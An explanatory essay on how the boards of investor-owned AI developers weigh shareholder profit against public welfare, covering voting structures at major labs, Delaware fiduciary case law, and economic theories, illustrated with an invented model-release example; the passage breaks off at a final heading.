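# How boards of private AI companies weigh shareholders' interests against the public's

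## What does a board do, and why is an AI company's board a special case?

Corporate governance is the set of rules and powers that determine who runs a company and for whose benefit. Investors own most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These companies' leaders make decisions that can help or harm many people who own no shares and have no vote. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides from a conference in Hamburg, makes the strong claim that the most consequential decisions about AI (what to train, how to test it, whom to give it to) are made inside corporations rather than governments. If that is even roughly right, it matters whether an AI company's directors may weigh the public's welfare against profit, whether they must, and whether they do.

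"Private" here means owned by investors rather than the state. Business people often use the word more narrowly, for a company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic stopped being private in that narrower sense on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq, a day after it priced them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It is still private in the wider sense, as are Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose shares have traded for years.

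### From shareholders to managers

Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them. The directors appoint the chief executive, set that person's pay, and dismiss a chief executive they have lost confidence in. The chief executive hires the other senior managers, and together they run the company. Most directors have other jobs and meet several times a year, so the board decides little of what the company does from week to week. It approves budgets, large deals and any sale of the company, and it oversees the managers who handle everything else.

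The release of a new AI model shows how indirect this power can be. At OpenAI, as the journalist Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt the release. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who makes the final decision there. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. A board can overrule its chief executive on a release, but it has to learn of the problem in time, and its most powerful threat is still to replace the chief executive.

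Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. A director who approves a merger without looking at the terms risks breaching the duty of care. One who steers a contract to a firm he secretly owns breaches the duty of loyalty.

Shareholders can enforce directors' duties. In 2023, Anthropic explained why it wanted an unusual structure for itself and listed three ways in which the default arrangement makes directors answer to shareholders. Shareholders elect and remove directors, they can sue directors for breach of duty, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. Nobody else has the right to elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic concluded that these mechanisms all push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests, whatever else the law permits directors to consider. Anthropic was arguing for its own design,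 but its account of the default is conventional.

### Votes and money can come apart

A corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. The founders file it with a state, which for most large American companies is Delaware. Each share has one vote by default, but a charter can create shares with ten votes or none, or a share that gives its holder no claim on profits but a great deal of say over who sits on the board.

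A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can control a company by owning more than about 9% of it, if everyone else's shares carry one vote each. If the founder holds a fraction *x* of all the shares, the founder outvotes everyone else combined when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means *x* must be greater than one eleventh.

Founders have a reason to want such shares. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms, which invest in young and risky companies, normally ask for board seats and preferred shares, a class with privileges that ordinary shares lack. As a group, these investors often end up with most of the votes, and can then influence who manages the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. Fan and Nguyen cite NetScaler, a startup where one venture firm came to own 60% and a founder was left with 3%.

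Anthropic's charter separates votes from money more thoroughly than most. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out that only Class A, which has one vote a share, was for sale. Class N has no votes and belongs mostly to business partners. Employees other than the founders get Class E, which votes on a few matters. The seven founders hold a single Class F share through a company of their own, and it has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds Class T, which elects a majority of the board. Classes E, F and T bring their holders no money.

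The position at five leading developers at the start of December 2026 is roughly this:

| AI developer | Company whose board is in charge | Who chooses that board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote on the other three |
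| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk, mainly through shares with ten votes each |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Shareholders, among whom the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |

The arrangement in the OpenAI row dates from a restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at that time as 26% for the Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors, so the Foundation appoints the whole board even though Microsoft held a larger stake. Delaware News (2025), announcing the terms on which the state's attorney general agreed not to object, confirms that only the Foundation can appoint directors. The Foundation can also remove them, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not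 For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. Shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation was still in control on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

xAI no longer has a separate set of owners, since SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May ahead of its sale of shares to the public, gives holders of the ten-vote Class B shares the right to elect a majority of the board, and Musk can fill those seats for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose annual reports have for years put the two founders' combined votes at slightly more than half. Zuckerberg's special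 voting rights at Meta are of the same kind, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* treats them as part of a wider fashion among technology companies for shielding founders from shareholder pressure.

Musk and Zuckerberg are also the chief executives of the companies they control. A board normally supervises the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf, but that arrangement hardly fits a company whose chief executive can replace the board. Only OpenAI and Anthropic let a mission guardian choose most of their directors. A mission guardian is a person or body with the power to put a company's social mission ahead of its investors' returns. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, a legal form whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests.

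### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on outsiders. Common examples are pollution from a factory, which is a cost, and research that other firms can build on, which is a benefit. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can ask for a better price or stop dealing with it. As Anthropic put it in the same 2023 explanation, the general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge the company for harm or pay it for benefits.

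Every large company has externalities, and most boards manage without trustees or nonprofit parents, partly because laws restrain the harm companies do. A limit or tax on emissions, for example, turns part of the harm into an expense for the company, so even directors who care only about profit will reduce it. Anthropic argues that AI is different for two reasons. Its possible effects are very large, including enormous gains in health as well as threats to national security and even to humanity as a whole. The technology has also moved faster than the laws and social norms that restrain other hazardous industries. The second reason would no longer apply if the law caught up, but until then more depends on what directors choose to do.

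How often the two interests conflict is debatable. Anthropic says they do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, since commercial success pays for safety research, and that the conflict to worry about is the rare extreme event. As a company that sells AI, it has an obvious interest in believing this. Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but regretted that the rule does not expressly cover other matters on which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

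Limited liability makes the problem worse when the harm is very large. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, and creditors or accident victims cannot take their houses or savings. The rule is useful because few people would invest in a company they do not run if its debts could ruin them. It also means that when a company does more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining losses.

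### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company has finished a new model and can release it now or in six months. The figures for this company are invented. Releasing now earns an extra $2 billion but adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $5 trillion. The company is worth $1 trillion, less than the valuation reported for OpenAI in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Suppose also that after an accident the courts would give everything the company has to the victims.

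The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. For the owners, that is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, since they cannot lose more than the company is worth. The victims would recover $1 trillion and be left with $4 trillion of uncompensated damage, so their expected loss is $4 billion.

| | Gain from releasing now | Expected loss | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
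| Owners | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion better off |
| Outsiders | none | $4 billion | $4 billion worse off |
| Society as a whole | $2 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion worse off |

In this example, a board that considers only the owners' money releases the model, while one that also counts everyone else's money decides to wait. Nobody has been careless or made a mistake in the calculations.

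The owners do better by waiting only if the added risk is above 0.2%, because 0.2% of $1 trillion is the $2 billion they would give up. For society the threshold is 0.04%, so risks between 0.04% and 0.2% are worth taking for the owners but not for society as a whole. This range would disappear if the worst possible accident cost no more than the company could pay and the courts always made it pay. It widens if the company might escape liability, for example because nobody can prove which model was involved. If the owners expected to pay nothing, no level of risk to outsiders would give them a financial reason to wait, apart from the damage to the company's reputation.

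This calculation leaves out a lot. Users may gain from having the model six months sooner, beyond what they pay for it, and if those gains exceeded $3 billion, society too would be better off with the early release. But some of the $2 billion may be revenue taken from competitors, which is no gain to society.

Competitors could change the answer in either direction. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, and the accident would be some misuse that either model makes possible, waiting gives up the money without preventing the accident. If competitors would also hold back once one company did, waiting improves safety more than the example assumes.

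No one knows the probability of such an accident to within a tenth of a percentage point. A director who honestly estimates it at 0.03% will think that releasing is right for everybody, while a colleague who estimates it at 0.3% will think it bad even for the owners. They could disagree about the release even if they agree about whose interests count.

Shareholders would also bear part of the outsiders' loss, because they live in the same world as the victims and many hold shares in other companies that a $5 trillion accident would damage. The example leaves this out. It also assumes that a board acting for shareholders must consider only their money in this one company, which is a legal claim as much as an economic one.

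## Does ordinary company law make directors put shareholders first?

Under Delaware law, directors must aim to increase the company's long-run value for its shareholders. They may spend its money on other people's welfare if they honestly believe that this will eventually benefit the shareholders, and judges rarely ask whether the belief is correct. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) states the common view that a traditional for-profit corporation aims only to maximise its shareholders' profits. That view is roughly right about the aim, but it overstates what a shareholder can force directors to do.

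These rules govern ordinary corporations such as Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI, as public benefit corporations, have a different duty.

### Henry Ford's dividend

The best-known statement of shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit, comes from a Michigan court case about the Ford Motor Company. Henry Ford owned 58% of the company and decided who sat on its board, while the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. In the year to July 1916 the company made a profit of almost $60 million, and it held about $54 million in cash and bonds. Ford stopped the special dividends, which had paid shareholders $41 million since 1911, and kept only a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. He planned to double the factory, build a smelter for iron ore, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could sell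 every car it made at the old price. The price cut alone would cost at least $48 million in a year.

Ford said he did all this to employ more men and spread the benefits of the business, though he could have defended it as a way to sell more cars. His testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" (shareholders), and that directors could choose how to pursue that end but could not replace it with another. The court upheld an order to pay a special dividend of about $19 million.

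The Dodges lost on nearly everything else. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to stop the expansion, remarking that judges "are not business experts", and let the directors set car prices. It also accepted that a company may build a hospital for its workers. The court did not need the famous sentence to award the dividend, because Michigan courts could already step in when directors held back profits that they could pay out without harming the business. Rhee (2023) says the famous sentence was gratuitous. A Michigan judgment also does not bind Delaware's courts, so the Delaware cases matter more.

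### The business judgment rule

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, distinguished what directors ought to do from the test a court applies when somebody sues them. For most decisions the test is the business judgment rule, which the same court set out in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010). The judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was in the company's best interests. The decision stands if it has any rational business purpose.

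A shareholder can overcome the presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal stake in it, had not informed themselves, or had acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is much harder.

Under this rule, Chandler wrote, courts will not question a rational judgment that a charitable gift, higher pay or a particular corporate culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Directors can easily justify spending on AI safety in the same way. They can say that six more months of testing will prevent lawsuits, reassure customers, keep engineers from resigning or avoid harsher regulation, and they don't have to prove that the benefits will exceed the cost. Laster thought directors should consider harm to society, since a company that makes itself a pariah will not create lasting value for its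 shareholders.

A 2010 case shows how much discretion directors have. Shortly before selling a division for about $700 a share, a company bought back its retired executives' shares at $162.46 each, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. The retired executives sued and lost. As Laster pointed out, the directors could just as lawfully have let the retirees keep their shares, if they believed that this generosity would make current staff work harder and stay longer.

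The rule equally protects a board that spends little on safety. Directors who think six more months of testing would waste money can refuse to pay for it, provided they have informed themselves and break no law. The duty of oversight also requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks. Many charters, including Meta's, excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

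### When directors admit that the purpose is not financial

Craigslist, an American website for classified advertisements, had three shareholders in 2007. Its founder, Craig Newmark, owned 42.6%, its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned 29%, and the auction company eBay owned 28.4%. Craigslist charged only for advertisements for jobs in some cities and for flats in New York. It sold no advertising space to other companies and had about 34 employees in San Francisco.

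When eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board against it. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which restricted eBay from buying more shares and kept it from selling its stake as one block. They offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9% as a result. They also changed how directors were elected so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat.

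Newmark and Buckmaster said that the poison pill would protect craigslist's culture of community service after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. Chandler admired the wish to serve communities but cancelled the pill. He reasoned that the two men had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, so they could not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected maximising shareholders' wealth. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He also cancelled the share offer but let the new election system stand.

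The judgment is narrower than that sentence suggests. Courts examine takeover defences more closely than ordinary decisions, so Newmark and Buckmaster had to show that they faced a real threat and had responded reasonably. Chandler did not believe their explanation and found that they had acted to punish eBay for competing. He never told craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and he noted that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only shareholders.

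They might have done better with a commercial argument. Chandler thought that free listings probably attracted the users whom employers and estate agents paid to reach, but the two men made no serious attempt to prove that their culture raised profits. The directors of an AI company have the same awkward incentive to give commercial reasons for their decisions. A decision to delay a model is legally safest if they describe it as an investment in the company's reputation, and most open to challenge if they say frankly that they are giving up shareholders' money to protect strangers.

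### When the company is for sale

Directors can easily defend safety spending because the company may recover the money later. That argument doesn't apply when the company is sold for cash, because the old shareholders will no longer have a stake in it.

In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon was resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride, which the financier Ron Perelman controlled. Revlon's board had given shareholders notes, a form of company debt, in exchange for some of their shares, and the notes had since lost value. Pantry Pride raised its bid in stages from $47.50 to $56.25 a share and said it would top any rival bid. The board agreed to sell to Forstmann Little, a private equity firm, for $57.25 a share, on terms that made further bidding harder. In return, Forstmann promised to support the value of the notes.

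In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided to sell the company, they had to get the best price for the shareholders and could not give up any of it to benefit the noteholders. Laster explained that treating lenders well might help an independent company borrow later, but Revlon was not going to remain independent.

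Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law firm's guide updated in June 2026, describes the duty as taking reasonable steps to get the best available price in a sale or other change of control. Lawyers still argue about what triggers it, and Terrell's *Revlon in Review* (2024) mentions extensive litigation and academic debate since 1986. Directors who have not decided to sell have more freedom. In a later case, the Court of Chancery let the board of Airgas, a gas supplier, keep its poison pill against a bid that the directors honestly thought was too low given the company's long-term value.

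Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows how this applies to a company with influence over public life. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk as a guardian of public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Under the Airgas decision, they could have refused if they honestly believed Twitter was worth more on its own, but the valuation made that hard to believe. The directors of an ordinary AI company would be in much the same position if the highest bidder planned to disband the company's safety team.

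### Shareholders who also own the rest of the economy

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to make directors legally responsible for the harm their company does to its shareholders' other investments. Institutions such as pension and index funds owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023. Most of them also held shares in many other companies, so their returns depended more on the whole economy than on Meta.

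McRitchie alleged that Meta had pursued users' attention in ways that harmed teenagers' mental health, political debate and vaccination. He argued that this raised Meta's profits but reduced the value of everything else its shareholders owned. Since directors owe duties to shareholders, and sensible shareholders diversify, he claimed that Meta's directors should have managed the company for people with a stake in the whole economy. He added that the directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much of their own wealth in Meta shares. If he had won, ordinary company law would have contained something close to a duty to avoid harmful externalities.

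Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that Delaware directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in the company those directors serve. In *Revlon*, a strong precedent for this view, many of the noteholders were probably still shareholders too, but the directors could not consider what they might lose on their notes.

Laster also doubted that McRitchie's rule would work. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whose research he cited, point out that an investor who owns several competing companies gains when they all produce less and charge more, although their customers lose. Such an investor might welcome a slower race between AI companies, but might welcome higher prices just as much. Delaware also has only about a million people and cannot make anybody use its law. Laster wrote that if it imposed strict rules on externalities, companies that disliked them could incorporate in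 another state.

He wanted governments to deal with externalities through regulation. Company law supports that in one respect, since directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, even if the fine would be smaller than the gain. Founders who want more than this can write it into the charter. Laster drafted sample clauses, including one that would restrict a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. Investors would have to be willing to buy shares on those terms.

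### Founders with most of the votes

According to McRitchie's complaint, Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta with 13.6% of its equity. If Meta gave up $1 billion of its value to make its products safer, Zuckerberg would lose $136 million and the other shareholders $864 million. A founder in this position can benefit the public largely with other shareholders' money, but nobody can outvote a founder who is indifferent to the public.

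Controlling founders have fiduciary duties too. A founder who takes over the board's work owes much the same duties as a director, and one who does business with the company may have to prove that the deal was fair. But a founder who only votes as a shareholder has a much lighter duty, which Laster described as a duty not to harm the company or its other shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Delaware law does not require controlling shareholders to sell their shares just because the price is high.

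For this reason a founder can refuse to sell to a bidder he distrusts, which Gadinis thinks Twitter's directors could not do. Nobody could buy control of Meta without Zuckerberg's agreement, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin could block a sale of Alphabet if they voted together. Newmark and Buckmaster had the same power at craigslist. Chandler observed that they could preserve its culture for as long as they kept their majority, and they lost their case only because they had used the board's powers against eBay.

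The public cannot hold a founder to good intentions. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but ABC News points out that the words were not legally binding.

### Britain and other American states

Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, they must "have regard to" the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. Lawyers call this "enlightened shareholder value". *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of companies that adopt AI, places it next to shareholder primacy on a scale of four models that ends with "stakeholder value".

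British directors must consider interests other than shareholders', while Delaware directors are allowed to but don't have to. In both places the goal is still to benefit shareholders. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes employees' ability to enforce the British duty as exceptionally limited. That duty adds even less protection when a British company is a wholly owned subsidiary, because its only shareholder is the parent company.

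More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers and local communities. States passed many of them during the takeover battles of the 1980s, and some apply even when directors are deciding whether to sell the company. Nearly all permit directors to consider these groups but do not require it, so such a statute could help a board reject a reckless buyer but would not force it to.

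### The release decision under Delaware law

In the invented example of a company that can release a model now or in six months, releasing now made the owners $1 billion better off and outsiders $4 billion worse off. A Delaware board could lawfully do either. To wait, the directors would have to honestly believe that waiting would bring the company at least $1 billion in other benefits, such as customers' trust. A judge could hardly call that belief irrational, because $1 billion is only 0.1% of the company's $1 trillion value. To release now, the directors would not have to count the outsiders' $4 billion loss, except for any effect on the company's own future. Either way, they would have to inform themselves first. Directors who approved the release without asking for the safety test results could lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

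If a board's minutes record that delaying an AI model will make the company worth less, and that the board is delaying it purely for the sake of people outside the company, a shareholder would have an argument like the Dodges' against Ford. The shareholder might not get much of a remedy, though. The judges in that case would not tell Ford how many cars to build, and judges are unlikely to order a company to release an AI model.

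If a law required the six months of testing and set a $500 million fine for skipping it, releasing early would still leave the owners $500 million better off, but the directors could not knowingly break the law for that gain. If the company were instead being sold for cash, and a bidder who planned to release at once offered $1 billion more than an equally reliable bidder who planned to wait, the directors would have to favour the higher bid.

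## Should directors of an AI company weigh the public's welfare?

A Delaware board can do a good deal for outsiders if it can find a commercial reason. Since the 1930s, scholars have debated the moral and economic question of whether directors should weigh the public's welfare even without such a reason. The best-known contributors were thinking of pollution, wages and takeovers, so some of their arguments fit an AI company badly.

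### Spending other people's money

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman treated a corporate executive as an employee of the shareholders, who should run the business as they wish. That usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". He argued that an executive who cuts pollution more than the law or the company's interests require is spending shareholders' money if profits fall, customers' money if prices rise, and employees' money if wages drop. Friedman compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he thought only elected governments should do. He also doubted that executives would spend the money well, because running a company does not give them expertise in problems such as inflation.

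The argument is much weaker when shareholders have agreed to the spending. Friedman did not object to a sole owner giving up his own profits, and he accepted that people may set up a corporation for some other purpose, such as running a hospital. Anyone who buys shares in a company whose charter includes a public mission alongside profit has accepted the "tax" in advance. A writer for ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, is otherwise wary of social goals but concedes that investors know what they are getting if a company announces at its founding that 1% of revenue will go to a cause, and keeps to that.

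Friedman's complaint therefore applies to Meta and Alphabet more than to Anthropic and OpenAI. But a promise to benefit humanity is much vaguer than a promise of 1% of revenue, so investors who accept it can't know how much they have agreed to give up.

### Accountable to everyone and so to no one

In 2001, the Harvard economist Michael Jensen offered another reason to give managers a single goal. He argued that managers who must serve shareholders, employees and the environment have no principled way to choose when these interests conflict, and can excuse failing one group by pointing to what they did for another. Jensen wanted managers to answer only for the company's long-run market value.

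In practice that standard is looser than it sounds, because the business judgment rule leaves managers with a single goal plenty of excuses too.

Jensen also thought that society does best when every company maximises its value, provided there are no monopolies or externalities. *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare* (2013), a critique of this kind of reasoning in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, breaks the case into four linked arguments and finds each quite weak. Jensen's proviso alone makes his argument hard to apply to AI, since the worry there is precisely about externalities. Like Friedman, he left externalities to governments.

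### Directors who have no reason to care

Bebchuk and Tallarita oppose a wider duty in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), although they share its aim of protecting stakeholders. Stakeholders are the people other than shareholders whom a company affects, such as employees, customers and local communities. The two Harvard scholars would rather protect them through laws and taxes than rely on directors, whose pay and careers depend on shareholders. They argue that allowing or even telling directors to help other people does not give them a reason to do it.

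Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel examined more than a hundred company sales in states whose constituency statutes let directors consider groups other than shareholders. The companies' leaders bargained for gains for shareholders and themselves, but generally got nothing for employees, communities or the environment. Bebchuk and Tallarita are also sceptical of the 2019 promise by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, to serve all stakeholders. Most of the chief executives signed without asking their boards, which suggests they did not expect to change much.

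They also think a wider duty does harm. Managers who are less accountable to shareholders may run the company worse, and a public that trusts companies to behave well may stop demanding laws. Their evidence on company sales does not test this last prediction, which is about politics.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also conclude that writing a social purpose into a benefit corporation's documents should not be expected, by itself, to help stakeholders much. But shareholders chose the directors of the companies they studied. At OpenAI and Anthropic, bodies charged with protecting the company's mission choose most of the directors, which removes one of the incentives they describe.

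*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against pressure from shareholders but overlooked everyone else with a stake in their profits. AI companies depend on scarce engineers, whom they pay partly in shares, and on technology companies that supply computing power and money, as Microsoft did for OpenAI. The chapter calls these engineers and companies "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will pull both developers towards profit.

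### The board as referee

Blair and Stout (1999) argue in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* that people other than shareholders have a claim on directors that doesn't depend on the directors' kindness. They start from projects that need several people's contributions, where nobody can tell how much of the result each person produced. For example, an engineer might spend five years mastering software that only one company uses. Her knowledge is worth little elsewhere, so whoever controls the company can underpay her afterwards. If she foresees this, she won't spend the five years. Fixing everyone's share in advance doesn't solve the problem, because each person can then work less and still benefit from the others' work. No contract could cover every possibility.

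In Blair and Stout's model, all the groups that invest in a company, including shareholders, hand control to the corporation and let an independent board divide the gains. The directors act as trustees for the corporation and must keep each important group satisfied enough to stay. Even a lazy board that wasted half the gains could be better for everyone than control by one group, if such control would deter nearly all investment by the others. Blair and Stout think American law already treats directors of public companies this way, which would explain why judges give directors so much freedom. *Team Production Revisited* (2021) concludes that the model still describes companies well, although shareholders have gained a lot of power since 1999.

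However, Blair and Stout's theory protects people who have contributed something to the company. A stranger harmed by an AI system has contributed nothing, and the board doesn't need that person's cooperation to keep the team together. Blair and Stout also limit the theory mainly to companies with many small shareholders and exclude those effectively controlled by one shareholder, so it hardly fits Meta. At an AI company whose engineers own shares, the whole team may want to release a risky AI model.

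### Shareholders who want more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that directors of many public companies should serve the shareholders, but argue that shareholders care about more than money. Someone who pays extra for free-range chicken because she cares about animals, or for an electric car because she cares about the climate, may want the companies she owns shares in to act on the same concerns. In a later article, *The New Corporate Governance*, they point out that some shareholders now press companies to take actions that may lower their market value.

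A follower of Friedman would tell the company to earn as much as it can and let shareholders give the money away. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, because a shareholder can make the same gift herself. They disagree when the profit and the damage are inseparable. Walmart once sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worried about shootings might have achieved more by stopping the sales than by spending their dividends on gun control. Releasing a dangerous AI model is similar, since no shareholder could use her dividend to undo the release.

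In their numerical example, a company can make $100 without polluting or $150 while causing $60 of damage to others. Clean production is better for society, because $150 minus $60 is only $90. Each shareholder counts other people's losses at some fraction λ of her own, where 0 means that she ignores them and 1 that she counts them in full. She votes for clean production if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

that is, if λ is more than 5/6. In general, λ must exceed the extra profit divided by the damage. The larger the damage, the less shareholders need to care about strangers in order to vote for caution. In the earlier example of an AI release, where outsiders lost four times what the owners gained, any λ above one quarter would be enough.

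A takeover can defeat shareholders who would vote this way. Suppose a company is worth $100 if run clean and $150 if run dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers shareholders $120 and warns that, if he wins, those who refused will be bought out for only $110. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she takes the $120, and the bidder then runs the company dirty and makes $30. Nobody can profit from buying a dirty company to clean it up, since a philanthropist would have to pay $150 for a company that would then be worth only $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They acknowledge that Delaware law and poison pills have made such bids difficult, but think that companies still drift because many boards wrongly believe they must maximise market value.

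Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. A critic in ProMarket replies that determined minorities such as labour unions may dominate these votes, and that a 51% majority could spend the other 49%'s money on its favourite cause. Managers could also pass off favours to friends as shareholder welfare, a danger that Hart and Zingales admit. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes, a ballot would only reveal how much weight he puts on other people's welfare.

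Mejia (2021), a professor at Fordham University, finds Hart and Zingales's proposal ethically inadequate. One gap is that the public's welfare counts only as far as shareholders care about it. If shareholders don't care, Hart and Zingales's rule leads to the same decisions as Friedman's.

### Can the law and the courts handle the harm?

Friedman and Jensen could both tell directors to pursue profit because they expected governments to deal with externalities. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary pollution, which regulators can limit and whose victims can sue.

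As in the release example, the threat of damages deters only up to the amount the company can pay, and beyond that the owners have no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $100 million to turn a possible $10 trillion disaster into a $5 trillion one, with the probability unchanged. The owners would gain nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt the company. Compulsory insurance could help by making the company pay for some of the risk in advance, but insurers can go bankrupt too, and they have no past cases on which to base their prices.

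Some harms can't be compensated, because courts can't bring back the dead and might not function after a large enough disaster. Safety law also tends to develop through accidents that lead to lawsuits and then to new rules, which doesn't help if the first accident is the catastrophe. When a release can't be undone, a board has a reason to wait if it expects to learn something in the meantime, because it can still release the model later. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example to a patient who dies before the model helps find a treatment. The case for delay is therefore stronger when the company is likely to learn something from it than when it would only face the same risk later.

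Friedman anticipated the complaint that politics is too slow. He replied that people who want companies to act first have failed to persuade their fellow citizens, and are trying to get by undemocratic means what they could not get democratically. This is a good reply when a legislature has considered a proposal and rejected it, but a much weaker one when legislators have not considered a danger because only the developer's staff know about it.

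Hart and Zingales doubt that the political process is efficient, and they argue that some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into a regulation. They also note that the US Supreme Court has given corporations a constitutional right to support political campaigns. Friedman told companies to stay "within the rules of the game", but companies can help write those rules. A director who followed his advice could honestly lobby against a safety law and then cite the lack of a law as permission.

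These gaps are a reason for somebody to protect the public, but Bebchuk and Tallarita would still question whether a company's directors will do it.

### Nobody elected them

Another problem with directors acting for the public is that the public did not choose them. Friedman called it intolerable that shareholders should choose executives who act as civil servants. His objection also applies to AI company directors who decide what humanity needs, since most of humanity cannot vote them out.

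But a board that ignores the public is also making a decision for it. A company that releases a risky model exposes people to possible harm without their agreement, which is more like taxation without representation than holding the model back would be. Friedman admired markets because in an ideal market nobody can coerce anybody else and everyone takes part voluntarily, but the bystanders in an AI accident would not have agreed to take part.

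The lack of a mandate therefore counts more heavily against some decisions than others. Directors need no special authority to hold back a dangerous model, because they are declining to risk other people's lives. Directors who used their company's models to swing an election for humanity's sake would be claiming a great deal of authority. Refusing to sell to a particular army is somewhere in between.

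A strict utilitarian, who judges actions only by their consequences, would reject this distinction and say that withholding a medical breakthrough can be as bad as causing an accident that kills as many people as the breakthrough would have saved.

Friedman's doubts about executives' expertise also apply to some decisions more than others. An AI developer may know more than any regulator about what its model can do, but that doesn't make the developer a good judge of how quickly AI should replace office workers.

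### Measuring the benefit of humanity

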